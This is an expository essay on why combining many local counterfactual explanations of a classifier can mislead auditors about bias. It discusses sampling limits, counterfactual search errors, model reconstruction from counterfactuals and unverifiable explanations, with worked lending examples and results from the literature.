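# Why aggregating local counterfactual explanations is an unreliable route to global conclusions about a model

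## What a counterfactual explanation says, and the step from one case to a whole model

A counterfactual explanation states how a person's data would have to differ for a model to reach a different decision about them. The usual example is a loan. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) describes a bank that refuses an applicant with an annual income of £30,000, and the explanation is that the applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. Much of the appeal of this explanation was that it doesn't describe the inside of the model. Wachter and colleagues had in mind people subject to automated decisions, who may want to understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, and who have little use for an account of a neural network's weights.

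Auditors and developers, by contrast, want to know how the model behaves across everyone it evaluates, preferably before it is deployed. They could generate many individual explanations and combine them, but the combination may mislead even if each explanation is true of the person it concerns.

### One applicant, in numbers

A classifier is a rule or program that takes a list of features and returns one of a fixed set of decisions. Suppose a lender's classifier adds an applicant's income to half their savings, both in thousands of pounds, and approves the loan if the total is at least 50. An applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 10 scores 35, so the lender refuses the loan. The decision boundary is the line where income plus half of savings equals 50.

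A counterfactual is an altered version of the applicant on the other side of that line, such as one with an income of 45,000 and the same savings. The counterfactual explanation is the change itself, here a 15,000 increase in income. If the applicant could make the change, it is also a recourse. Many papers treat "counterfactual" and "recourse" as synonyms, though a counterfactual that changes age or race offers no recourse. The affected population is everyone who gets the unfavourable decision.

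Cost measures how difficult a change is, usually as a distance. The choice of distance can change which counterfactual is closest, even for the same applicant and model. If cost is the total number of pounds changed, the lowest-cost change for this applicant is an extra 15,000 of income; using savings alone would take 30,000. If cost is straight-line distance, the nearest point on the boundary is 12,000 more in income and 6,000 more in savings, a distance of about 13,400.

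Wachter and colleagues turned the search for a counterfactual into an optimisation problem that most later work still uses in some form. Write x for the person's data, x′ for a candidate counterfactual, f for the model's score, y′ for the desired score and d for the distance:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2+d(x,x')$$

The squared term penalises a candidate that misses the desired score, and the distance term penalises one that strays far from the original person. The number λ sets the balance between them. In practice the algorithm solves for x′, raises λ and solves again, until the score is close enough to the target. The model itself stays fixed throughout. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggested, as a first choice open to refinement, adding up the absolute changes in the features after dividing each by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure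 of how widely the feature varies across the data:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

A large change then counts for less in a feature that varies a lot, and the solutions tend to change only a few features, which keeps the explanations short. The survey *On Explaining Unfairness* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) uses a constrained form, which minimises d(x, x′) subject to the model giving x′ a different decision from x.

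### What a single explanation leaves out

A counterfactual explanation lists only the features that change and implicitly holds everything else about the person constant. In the lending example, an income of 45,000 is enough for an applicant with savings of 10,000, but an applicant with no savings would still be rejected at that income.

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, illustrate this with a toy classifier that chooses an outing for a friend from the temperature and the friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day, it picks the cinema for a friend who likes reading, but changing the activity to skiing changes the decision to the mountains. On a mild day it sends a skier to the cinema as well, so "likes skiing" reverses the first decision without ruling out the cinema in general. The condition that rules out the cinema in every case is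 "freezing, and likes skiing"; the local explanation left out the temperature because it was already freezing. Amgoud and Cooper proved, for features with finitely many values, that explainers which look for the closest input with a different decision all give this weaker guarantee, which applies only to the case being explained, and that nearly all existing explainers are of this kind. They write that the trade-offs between local and global counterfactuals "remain poorly understood".

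The omission matters a good deal when the feature left out is race. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and law school entrance exam score, using a dataset on which models readily pick up a bias against Black students. For each of five students, they then looked for changes that would have produced an average predicted grade. For the three white students, the counterfactual changed only the exam score, in one case from 18.3 to 34.9. For the two Black students, it changed both the exam score and race. Someone who saw only the white students' explanations would have no hint that race affected the predictions.

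Wachter and colleagues concluded from this that, with distances like theirs, a counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the model's treatment of that person depends on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant. When they introduced the method, they already thought that large-scale statistical analysis, rather than explanations of individual decisions, was likely to be the best tool for finding systematic bias.

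### Three questions about a whole model

"Is the model biased?" can mean several things, and the evidence that would settle one of them may be useless for another.

An auditor may want to know whether the model uses a protected attribute such as race or sex. Here a single case can be enough for a yes: if changing only the applicant's race reverses the decision, the model uses race. No pile of closest counterfactuals that happen to leave race alone will establish a no. For that, one would have to alter the attribute directly, across all the inputs that matter. (This is also distinct from counterfactual fairness, which, as Fragkathoulas and colleagues explain, uses a causal model to ask what the prediction would have been had the person belonged to another group.)

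Another concern may be whether some groups find it harder to reverse a refusal. Testing this requires finding the least effort each refused person would need to obtain the favourable decision, then comparing the average for each group. A difference between the averages is a recourse bias. A single striking case cannot establish this bias, and neither can estimates of effort that exceed the true minimums.

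A developer may instead ask which changes work for most people. The answer is an action, such as "raise income by 15,000", and its coverage, which is the share of the affected population whose decision the action reverses. Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, wanted such summaries to help decision makers judge whether a model is fit to deploy, for example by showing how the available recourses differ between racial groups.

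Model bias, a difference in the rule that the model applies to two groups, can point in the opposite direction from recourse bias. Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023), in *GLOBE-CE*, built a small decision tree to show this. It demands more of women than of men, but the men and women it refuses are in different situations:

| Refused applicants | What they lack | Cost of acquiring it | Share of the refused in that group |
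|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Job and property | 2 | 90% |
| Men | Healthcare | 1 | 10% |
| Women | Job, property and savings | 3 | 10% |
| Women | Healthcare | 1 | 90% |

The average cost is 1.9 for refused men and 1.2 for refused women, even though the rule is stricter for women, who must also have savings. Average cost depends on the applicants as well as the model. If the shares among women were reversed, their average would rise to 2.8 and the recourse bias would turn against them, with no change to the model.

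People find this hard to see from the rules alone. In a small user study by Ley and colleagues, eight machine learning practitioners saw the rules without costs or shares. Seven reported a bias in the recourses, but none described it correctly. Another eight saw the same rules with costs and shares, and seven of them described the bias correctly.

### Four ways of combining local explanations

Most proposals for drawing a global conclusion from many local explanations do one of four things. Some average the distance between each person and their counterfactual within each group, which the fairness literature calls burden. Others count how often each feature changes in each group's counterfactuals. PreCoF, a method that Fragkathoulas and colleagues survey, compares these frequencies to look for the causes of unfair treatment. A third kind clusters similar people or similar changes and gives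 each cluster one explanation. A fourth selects a few counterfactuals from a large pool. *GCFX* (2026) does this for models that take graphs as inputs, repeatedly adding the candidate that most extends the set's coverage.

All four lose information, and each loses different information. The alternative is to search from the start for a global counterfactual explanation, which is a small set of rules, actions or directions meant to work for a whole population or group. There is now also a recognised level between the individual and the population. *CEL* (2026), a benchmark of counterfactual methods, has a separate category for "group-wise" methods, which produce explanations for subgroups.

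### The doubt about aggregation

The best-known statement of the worry comes from two papers by Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni. In *Global Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), they observed that a local explanation may suggest that a credit model is not biased against a protected attribute even though a net bias exists across all inputs. They described aggregating local explanations as a potential remedy, but since counterfactuals generally take a lot of computation, they wrote that it was "not evident that such an approach would scale well or even retain accuracy". In their 2023 paper, they repeated the argument, writing that a local explanation "cannot represent the bias of the entire model" and that it is not evident that aggregation would scale well or "lead to reliable conclusions about a model's behaviour".

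Neither paper supports this doubt with a theorem. The reason given is the amount of computation required, which directly affects whether aggregation scales. It affects reliability only indirectly, for instance if an auditor saves computation by explaining too few cases or using a hasty search. The 2023 paper separately states that reliability requires maximum coverage and minimum average cost, where cost measures the size of the changes. If two groups are equally far from the decision boundary but the search returns needlessly large changes for one of them, the results will show a bias that does not exist. The same kind of error can also hide a real bias.

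By that standard, aggregation seems to have some promise. A local search that found the lowest-cost counterfactual for every refused person would have full coverage and minimum cost by construction, and its averages would correctly answer the question about recourse costs. Real generators may not come close to this with a practical amount of computation. Aggregation is less suited to the question about protected attributes, because even exact closest counterfactuals can leave out race when the model uses it.

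The main experiments in the two papers did not test this doubt either, because they did not include aggregated local explanations in their comparisons. In 2022, Ley and colleagues compared AReS, the rule-based global method of Rawal and Lakkaraju, with their own faster versions of it. In 2023, they compared GLOBE-CE, their new global method, with AReS and a faster AReS on four datasets and three types of model. In the appendix to the 2023 paper, they call the baselines in the original AReS work "notably weak", giving the naive averaging of individual explanations as their example, and mention accumulated local costs as a possible future baseline that could be challenging to beat.

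Rawal and Lakkaraju's earlier work does make a direct comparison. They built a model that required people of one race to change twice as many features as others, and showed participants either an AReS summary or an average of individual recourses. The individual recourses came from AR-LIME, which derives each person's recourse from a linear approximation to the model around that person. Nine of the ten people with the AReS summary detected the bias, against two of the ten with the averages. When a neural network replaced the constructed model, 88.9% of people with the summary detected the bias, against 44.4% with the averages.

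It is a real result against averaging, though I-for-one comparisons of this size leave room for other explanations.

The constructed model was itself a two-level set of rules, the form AReS uses for its summaries. AR-LIME also generated recourses of uneven quality. In one of Rawal and Lakkaraju's credit experiments with a neural network, its recourses worked for only about 10% of refused applicants. When the model was a logistic regression, which is already linear, both groups of participants detected the bias equally often, at 88.9%. Those with the AReS summary still described it correctly more often (66.7% against 44.4%). These results suggest that at least part of the problem lay in the individual recourses, before anyone averaged them.

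## Deciding which cases to explain, and how many

Before combining explanations, an auditor has to decide which people's cases to explain. The simplest policy is to pick people at random. The limits of random selection are easy to work out because they don't depend on the model or the explanation method.

### What random cases can find

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a model uses applicants' sex. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) describes a baseline test that needs no explanations. The auditor draws random pairs of inputs that are identical except for sex and looks for a pair whose two inputs get different decisions.

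If the decisions differ in a share ε of all pairs, then n independent pairs will all miss the dependence with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Keeping that probability at or below 5% requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

which comes to 299 pairs when ε is 1% and 2,995 when it is 0.1%. Neither the number of features nor the complexity of the model appears in the formula, so 299 pairs do as well for a large neural network as for the lender's two-feature rule. But 299 matching pairs don't show that the model ignores sex. They would still miss a dependence present in 0.5% of pairs about 22% of the time. The share also depends on where the pairs come from, since 1% of real applicants and 1% of all the forms someone could fill in are different things.

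Explaining a random sample of cases can also miss problems in small subgroups. If a model mistreats a subgroup that makes up 0.1% of applicants, 1,000 random cases will include nobody from it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. On average they will include one member, whose explanation could hardly support an estimate for the whole subgroup. An auditor who can name the subgroup should sample from it directly, because collecting 100 members at random would take about 100,000 applicants. Auditors can't do this for a subgroup nobody has thought of, and small subgroups are common when attributes are combined. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combinations, so the average combination contains less than 0.1% of people.

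### When one explanation is enough

Local counterfactuals can do far better than random testing if the model is simple enough. Yadav and colleagues proved that for a linear classifier, one exact closest counterfactual is enough to determine whether the model uses a feature, if closeness is measured by straight-line distance.

Suppose the classifier approves an applicant x when w·x + b is at least zero, where w holds one weight per feature. The nearest point x″ on the decision boundary minimises ‖x″ − x‖² subject to w·x″ + b = 0. Adding the constraint to the objective with a multiplier 2λ and setting the derivative to zero gives

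$$x-x''=\lambda w,\qquad \lambda=\frac{w\cdot x+b}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

The counterfactual has to lie just across the boundary, so it is slightly further in the same direction. The total change is therefore a non-zero multiple of w, and a feature does not change exactly when its weight is zero.

The lender's rule has weights of 1 for income and ½ for savings, and b is −50. For the applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 10, w·x + b is −15 and ‖w‖² is 1.25, so λ is −12, which gives a change of 12 in income and 6 in savings. The two changes are in the same ratio as the weights. If the form also asked for age and the counterfactual left it unchanged, the auditor could conclude from this one refusal that the model ignores age for everybody. Without explanations, the number of queries needed to learn the classifier would grow in proportion to the number of features.

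### Where the proof breaks down

Whether one counterfactual is enough to recover a linear boundary depends on how distance is measured. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that one is enough under any distance that is smooth in the way straight-line distance is. The sum of absolute changes, which Wachter and colleagues used, is not smooth in this sense. Under that distance, there is always a closest counterfactual that changes only one feature, the one that moves the score most per unit of distance.

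For the lender, that feature is income. Every refused applicant's closest counterfactual raises income and leaves savings unchanged, so an auditor who counted changed features across a million refusals would find only changes to income. Explaining more cases can't correct this, because the direction of the change doesn't depend on the applicant's starting income or savings.

The missing information is in the positions of the counterfactuals, which a summary of only the changes leaves out. An applicant with savings of 10 reaches the boundary at an income of 45, and one with savings of 20 reaches it at 40, so an extra 10 of savings lowers the income needed by 5. Otto and colleagues used this idea to recover the boundary from p + 1 suitably chosen counterfactuals, where p is the number of features.

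SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from each feature, has a similar problem. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a function on ring-shaped data that clearly depends on a feature whose SHAP value is zero at every point of the ring. Averaging over all the real cases would therefore also give zero. This can happen because SHAP also evaluates the function at points off the ring, and the values there can hide the dependence. Their remedy was to average over cases made by shuffling each column of the data separately, which include combinations of values that no real case has. If the SHAP value is zero across all such combinations, the feature is irrelevant. That guarantee is specific to SHAP, but it is a good reason not to assume that explaining every real case is enough.

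Yadav and colleagues' proof also assumes that every feature can take any numerical value, which is not true of race or sex as datasets usually record them. Suppose the lender codes membership of a group as 0 or 1 and adds half a point for members, as much as £500 of extra income would add. A non-member who scores 49 can cross the boundary with £800 more income and £400 more savings, at a squared distance of 0.8. Switching group as well would reduce the money needed, but the switch alone adds 1 to the squared distance, bringing the total to 1.2. The closest counterfactual therefore leaves the group unchanged, even though the model uses it.

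The most serious limitation is that few models have a straight boundary. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024) showed in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* that the line from an input to its closest counterfactual meets any smooth boundary at a right angle. On a curved boundary, the change from input to counterfactual therefore gives the slope where the line crosses, which may be quite different from the slope elsewhere.

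Boundaries made of separate pieces are worse, because a feature may matter on only one piece. Suppose the lender deducts ten points from applicants over 60, but only if their savings exceed £30,000. The applicant with savings of £10,000 still has the same closest counterfactual, about 13,400 away, because the new condition only affects points more than 20,000 away. Age doesn't change in that explanation, or in those of the many other applicants far from the condition. If only 0.1% of applicants are close enough for it to matter, the auditor again has a 37% chance of missing them all in 1,000 random cases.

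### What a finite set of counterfactuals rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) put this problem in general terms in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They start from everything the auditor already knows about the model, such as that it is a decision tree, and the model's decision on one input. An explanation of that decision is informative if, for a random sample of other inputs, it has a positive probability of ruling out some pattern of predictions that was possible before.

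For decision trees of unlimited depth, and for continuous functions in general, any finite number of counterfactuals is provably uninformative if the auditor knows only that each one gets a different decision from the case it explains. A sufficiently flexible model can match them all and still make any predictions on the rest of the sample. These counterfactuals become informative if the auditor knows that the tree has limited depth.

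Exact closest counterfactuals are informative for the flexible models too. If the nearest input with a different decision is 13,400 away, every nearer input must get the same decision as the applicant. A thousand exact counterfactuals therefore establish the model's decisions inside a thousand balls, one around each applicant, some of which may overlap. Outside the balls, the auditor needs a further assumption about the model. Most practical searches return inexact counterfactuals, which don't establish the decisions inside the balls either.

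Günther and colleagues count only what an auditor can exclude with certainty and leave arguments from high probability to future work, so their result doesn't conflict with the 299 pairs, which worked for any model. Random pairs support a claim about how common a dependence is, with a stated risk of error, but they don't establish what the model decides for any particular input outside the sample. I think auditors should usually be content with the statistical claim, provided they report it as one.

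### Rebuilding the model from its counterfactuals

The most ambitious way to combine counterfactuals is to reconstruct the model from them. Most research on this treats it as theft, in which a customer copies a company's model by querying it, but the results also indicate how much an auditor could learn.

Dissanayake and Dutta's method begins with the right angle. Each closest counterfactual gives a point on the boundary and the slope there, and so a flat surface that touches the boundary at that point. If the approved region is convex, meaning that it has no dents, these surfaces enclose it, and each new one trims the enclosure. Dissanayake and Dutta proved that with n random queries and d features, the expected share of inputs on which the copy disagrees with the model shrinks roughly as

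$$n^{-2/(d-1)}$$

The theorem requires exact counterfactuals, a convex approved region with a smoothly curving boundary, and a large n. It also measures disagreement over inputs spread evenly across the whole space, where real applicants may be rare. Under those conditions, the number of features has a drastic effect on the number of queries:

| Features | Increase in queries to halve the error | Increase in queries to cut the error tenfold |
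|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 11 | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| 21 | About 1,000 times | 10 billion times |

In Dissanayake and Dutta's synthetic tests on spherical boundaries, the error fell faster than this, so the table is probably pessimistic for some models.

The same paper drops the convexity condition for a common type of neural network whose boundary consists of flat pieces. It divides the input space into small cells and assumes that the boundary is flat within each cell it crosses. One closest counterfactual in each crossed cell is then enough to reconstruct the boundary. If the boundary crosses k cells, and a share v of all inputs have their closest counterfactual in the cell that is hardest to hit, the chance of a complete reconstruction after n queries is at least 1 − k(1 − v)ⁿ. With 100 crossed cells and a v of 0.1%, reaching 95% takes about 7,600 queries. The calculation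 is the same as for the missed subgroup, except that the auditor now has to avoid missing any of 100 cells.

Approximate copies need far fewer queries. Dissanayake and Dutta trained neural networks to imitate other neural networks, using a penalty that pushed the copy's decision boundary towards the counterfactuals. With 400 queries and a known architecture, the copies agreed with the originals on 94% to 99% of test cases across four datasets on income, criminal justice and credit. That would be good enough for many purposes, but an audit for bias may depend on the cases where the copy and the original disagree. A copy could be wrong about every member of a 0.1% subgroup and still agree with the original on 99.9% of cases.

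Models built from decision trees can be copied exactly. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) gave the first method that provably reconstructs the decisions of trees and forests from closest counterfactuals. The method starts with a box containing the whole input space and obtains the counterfactual closest to the box's centre. Each feature that changes marks a threshold in the model, so the method cuts the box there and repeats the process in each part. When a box contains no counterfactual, every input in it gets the same decision, so the method doesn't divide it further.

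In one example, the centre is (0.5, 0.5) and the first counterfactual is (0.5, 0.4). The first feature doesn't change, although the tree also splits on that feature at 0.7. The method finds that threshold only by searching again inside one of the smaller boxes.

On COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset, Khouna and colleagues reconstructed forests of 100 trees, with about 6,855 nodes on average, from about 130 queries. But their version of COMPAS has only five features, three of them binary, so a large forest can be equivalent to a fairly simple rule. In the worst case, the number of queries grows as (n/p)ᵖ, where n here is the number of thresholds and p is the number of features with at least one threshold. Ten thresholds on each of five features would give on the order of 100,000 queries, and ten on each of ten features would give on the order of 10 billion.

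The method also requires the auditor to be able to restrict the search to a chosen box and learn for certain when that box contains no counterfactual. An ordinary collection of explanations, such as those given to 130 past defendants, wouldn't allow either.

Choosing each case based on earlier answers also helps with narrower questions. Yadav and colleagues audited decision trees using the path that each input takes through the tree, and picked new inputs to explore branches they hadn't yet seen. On a credit dataset with a tree of 1,030 nodes, they needed 54 queries on average to find that the tree used sex, compared with 905 for random testing. The comparison somewhat favors the path method, because finding sex anywhere on a path counted as success, whereas random testing had to find a pair of inputs with different decisions.

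### Explanations from a provider the auditor doesn't trust

The discussion so far has assumed that the explanations are truthful, but a company under investigation may have reasons to supply misleading ones. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many cases an outsider needs to check the explanations. The auditor receives a random sample of inputs, with the model's decision and explanation for each, and can't ask about other inputs.

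A local explanation here is a region around an input, together with a simple classifier that should match the model inside that region. An auditor estimates how often the mismatch exceeds a chosen tolerance. An explanation's local mass is the probability that a random input falls in its region, and the explainer's locality is the smallest local mass it produces for any input. If the locality is one in a million, an auditor may need millions of cases to find even a few that fall inside the smallest region.

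Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that this difficulty is unavoidable in general. For any auditor, some model and explainer will make it fail with probability at least one third unless the number of cases is roughly proportional to 1/locality. They also gave an auditing method that succeeds with about that many cases, so the number needed depends mainly on locality.

An explanation's local mass can be tiny when there are many features. In one example, the data lie on three concentric spheres and the model gives the middle sphere a different decision from the other two. A linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere either gets at least a sixth of its region wrong or has a local mass of at most 3^(1−d), where d is the number of features. With 21 features, that bound is less than one in three billion.

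The definition covers Anchors, which explains a decision with a box of inputs that mostly get the same decision. It also covers gradient methods and LIME, which approximate the model near the input with a linear one. It doesn't cover SHAP, and counterfactuals are not among the examples. A bare counterfactual makes a claim about only one other input, so an auditor with access to the model can check the claim with one query.

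The claim that a counterfactual is the closest one does fit the definition. The region is the ball around the applicant that reaches as far as the counterfactual, and the simple classifier gives everyone in the ball the applicant's decision. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's auditing method should therefore work for estimating how often more than a tolerable share of the people in such a ball get a different decision. Their impossibility result doesn't automatically apply to these balls, because its proof uses an explainer with box-shaped regions.

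An auditor who can query the model freely can also sample points inside the ball, as Yadav and colleagues suggest. Whenever a point gets a different decision, the auditor takes it as the new counterfactual and repeats the search in the smaller ball. If 299 random points all get the applicant's decision, the auditor can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the ball gets a different one. But with 20 features, only about a millionth of the ball's volume lies less than half as far from the applicant as the counterfactual does, so the sample would almost certainly include no points from that region.

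## Finding a counterfactual for each case: search errors and multiple answers

Once an auditor has chosen the cases, a generator has to find a counterfactual for each. Checking that a candidate reverses the decision takes one query to the model, but showing that it is the smallest change that does so requires ruling out every smaller one, which most generators don't do.

### How generators search

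Gradient methods, such as the one Wachter and colleagues proposed, start from the person's data and repeatedly move in the direction that improves the model's score fastest. The fastest direction at the start may lead to a distant part of the decision boundary even though a nearer part lies in another direction. If the target score is well above the approval threshold, the search continues past the boundary. The scores of decision-tree forests stay flat and then jump, so gradient methods have no slope to follow.

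Random search doesn't need a slope. Growing Spheres samples points in wider and wider shells around the person until one of them gets a different decision. If approved inputs fill only 0.1% of a shell, 1,000 samples from it will all miss them about 37% of the time. Genetic search improves on blind sampling by varying and recombining a population of candidates and keeping the best. MOC, a genetic generator, looks for good trade-offs between distance, the number of changed features and other goals. It stops when its budget runs out, whether or not it has reached the minimum.

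Other methods start from an example in the data. The What-If method returns the nearest person whom the model approves. NICE starts with a person like that and copies their values into the applicant's record, one feature at a time, until the decision changes. In the comparison in *NICE* (2021), only these two methods found a counterfactual for everyone. But the size of the changes they propose depends on who is in the data, so an applicant with few similar approved people may get a counterfactual that requires large changes.

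Exact solvers translate the model and the cost function into mathematical constraints, then search until they can prove that no counterfactual has a lower cost. For forests and other combinations of trees, *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) compares four families of solver: constraint programming, mixed-integer programming, and two that work on logical formulas, SAT and MaxSAT. Neural networks are harder to search exactly. In a common design, each unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so a network with 128 units has up to 2¹²⁸ combinations of active and inactive units. A solver can rule out most of these without checking them one by one, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently.

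### How far the results are from the minimum

Generators that can't prove their answers minimal are known as heuristics. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026), in *Counterfactual Maps*, measured several of them against the true minimum for random forests of 100 trees. Their exact method divides the input space into boxes within which the forest's decision is constant, then finds the nearest box with the desired decision. The table gives the share of searches that failed and, for the successful ones, the average cost as a multiple of the minimum:

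| Dataset | DiCE: failed | DiCE: cost | Feature Tweaking: failed | Feature Tweaking: cost | LIRE: failed | LIRE: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivism | 15.1% | 1.0 | 41.4% | 1.0 | 0% | 1.1 |
| Credit risk | 16.6% | 1.3 | 63.0% | 1.0 | 0% | 1.3 |
| Medical (BC) | 2.2% | 2.8 | 93.2% | 1.6 | 0% | 2.3 |
| Medical (PD) | 1.0% | 4.4 | 79.3% | 3.2 | 0% | 2.4 |
| Seeds | 1.0% | 4.8 | 78.5% | 1.9 | 0% | 3.4 |

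Feature Tweaking looks for a different path through one tree at a time, so the other trees can outvote the change. LIRE searches only regions that contain training data, which guarantees a valid counterfactual but can exclude the closest one. DiCE samples candidates and aims for a diverse set of explanations, so comparing it on distance alone is somewhat unfair. Still, an auditor who used it to estimate minimum distances would be off by a factor of nearly five on one dataset and hardly at all on another.

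In *DASH*, Pal, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tested ten heuristics for finding counterfactuals for neural networks, using 9,000 searches across four datasets. The strongest of the nine older methods, PGD-bisect, follows the gradient across the decision boundary and then moves back towards the person's original data. It returned a valid counterfactual in 93.6% of searches, but only 41.1% of searches produced one whose change was within 5% of the smallest found by any of the ten heuristics.

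Their own method, DASH, did this in 94.6% of searches. It also came within 1% of the minimum in 82.7% of the 3,448 cases where an exact solver had proven it. Heuristics can therefore get very close to the minimum. But the solvers attempted 5,400 cases with a limit of 60 seconds each, and the ones they finished may well have been the easier ones.

Success rates can vary even more than costs. In Rawal and Lakkaraju's tests with a three-layer neural network, AR-LIME's recourses worked for 99.40% of the affected population on COMPAS but only 10.26% on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. AR-LIME's linear approximation of the network probably caused the failures, because the same recourse method succeeded for 100% of people on both datasets when the model was a logistic regression and needed no approximation. Rawal and Lakkaraju averaged costs only over successful recourses, so AR-LIME's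 average cost for German Credit covered about a tenth of the refused applicants.

Other generators' coverage also varies widely. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019), which introduced an exact solver called MACE, tested rival generators on sets of 500 refused cases and found coverage ranging from 0% to 100% across tests. A failed search does not show that the person has no recourse. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that heuristics may miss a counterfactual that exists.

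### How search errors create and hide bias

Ley and colleagues illustrate their requirement of minimum cost and maximum coverage with diagrams of two groups at various distances from a decision boundary. It is easy to put numbers to the argument:

| Search error | True average cost | Reported average cost | What the auditor would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overshoots by 10% for group A and 60% for group B | A 2.0, B 2.0 | A 2.2, B 3.2 | B is worse off by 1.0, though the groups are level |
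| Overshoots by 50% for A and is exact for B | A 2.0, B 3.0 | A 3.0, B 3.0 | The groups are level, though B is worse off by 1.0 |
| Exact where it succeeds, but fails for half of B | A 2.0, B 3.0 | A 2.0, B 1.0 | B is better off by 1.0, though it is worse off by 1.0 |

In the last row, half of group B needs a change of 1.0 and the other half needs 5.0, but the search succeeds only for the nearer half. If the farther half had needed 3.0 instead, both groups would have needed the same average change, and the same search failure would have suggested a bias against A. Reporting coverage of 100% for A and 50% for B would show readers that the averages aren't comparable, but they still couldn't correct the averages, because a failed search puts no upper limit on the change a person needs.

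When coverage is complete, the effect of the overshoots is simple to write down. Let C be a group's true average cost and e the average amount by which the search exceeds the minimum. The reported gap is then

$$(C_B+e_B)-(C_A+e_A)=(C_B-C_A)+(e_B-e_A)$$

Only the difference between the two groups' average errors distorts the gap between them. If a search overshoots by 0.5 for everybody, both averages are wrong but the gap is right. If it overshoots by 30% for everybody, true averages of 2.0 and 3.0 become 2.6 and 3.9, which exaggerates the gap but still identifies the group that is worse off. A poor generator can therefore still be useful for comparing groups, but the auditor needs some reason to believe that its errors are similar in both.

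Explaining more people doesn't remove the difference between the errors. If individual costs in each group have a standard deviation of 1.0, an audit of 100 people from each group would report the false gap in the first row of the table as 1.0 ± 0.28 at 95% confidence. With 10,000 from each, the margin shrinks to 0.03. The larger audit measures the generator's behaviour more precisely, which makes its false conclusion look more convincing. The extra computation would be more useful if the auditor used it to search harder for each person's minimum.

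Search errors can only inflate costs, because no valid counterfactual can have a cost below the true minimum. The cost of the one the search finds is therefore an upper limit on that minimum. If the auditor can also obtain a lower limit for the other group, the two limits can prove a bias. Suppose the reported average for A is 2.2, with full coverage, and a solver proves that B's average is at least 3.0. The true gap is then at least 0.8, however much the search overestimated A's costs.

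For forests, Khouna and colleagues offer a version of their exact method that needs less computation and supplies both limits. It examines only some of the boxes and uses the distance to the unexamined part of the space to calculate how much closer a better counterfactual could be. The two limits coincided for every case in their tests, so all the counterfactuals it returned were provably minimal.

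### Whether the errors differ between groups

Most comparisons of generators report errors by dataset rather than by group, so there is little direct evidence on this point. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (2021) concluded from its experiments that heuristic explanations can be much more complex than necessary and "sensitive to the subject or subject group".

*Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (Cavus and Yardimci, 2026) compares three counterfactual generators, What-If, NICE and MOC, on the same models. The comparison covers five credit and income datasets, three types of model and up to 50 refused people per group. All three generators returned valid counterfactuals for everybody, so checking validity or coverage would not have revealed a problem. Yet the size of the cost gap against the disadvantaged group depended on the generator (p = 0.014 for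 distance). What-If produced significantly larger gaps, while MOC's were close to zero on all five datasets.

Cavus and Yardimci attribute this to the density of the data. This could happen with the lender from the earlier example, who approves applicants if their income plus half their savings is at least £50,000. Suppose two refused applicants from different groups each have an income of £30,000 and savings of £10,000, and What-If has to keep group membership fixed. If we measure a change by the total pounds added to income and savings, both applicants need at least £15,000 more. In the larger group, the nearest approved person might have an income of £46,000 and the same savings, a change of £16,000. In the smaller group, the nearest might have an income of £52,000 and savings of £12,000, a change of £24,000. The search overshoots the minimum by 7% for one applicant and 60% for the other,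 although the lender applies the same rule to both.

Cavus and Yardimci call MOC the most equitable of the three generators. That description is fair if a lender sends MOC's explanations to applicants, because people in one group would otherwise receive more demanding advice. The result is harder to interpret as evidence about the models. The smallest change that would alter a model's decision for each applicant doesn't depend on the generator, and Cavus and Yardimci didn't compute it, so MOC's small gaps between groups could be accurate or could hide real differences.

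The experiment's measure also records any gap that favors the disadvantaged group as zero. Chance variation alone therefore produces a positive average, which is larger for generators whose costs vary more. One dataset included only 14 refused people from the disadvantaged group. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of generator can change an audit's result, but it can't show which result was right.

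These errors are unintentional, but a developer can also build a model that looks fair under such searches while treating groups differently.

### Different answers for the same person

Different generators can also suggest changing different features for the same person. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, reports that even very similar methods produce significantly different counterfactuals, and that experiments have identified no single best method. The *CEL* benchmark, which covers 14 methods, also identified no single best method. Among its generators for individual cases, CADEX found the closest counterfactuals, DiCE changed the fewest features, and SACE produced much more distant counterfactuals that fitted the data well. Two auditors could each choose a reputable generator and get quite different lists of changes for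 the same applicants.

A single generator can return different counterfactuals for the same person from one run to the next. *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (2024) combines nine generators to produce a varied set of explanations, and uses this variation between runs to add more by restarting Growing Spheres with 20 different random seeds. Having several explanations to choose from can help an applicant, but in an audit that runs the generator once per person, the random seed partly determines which explanation is counted.

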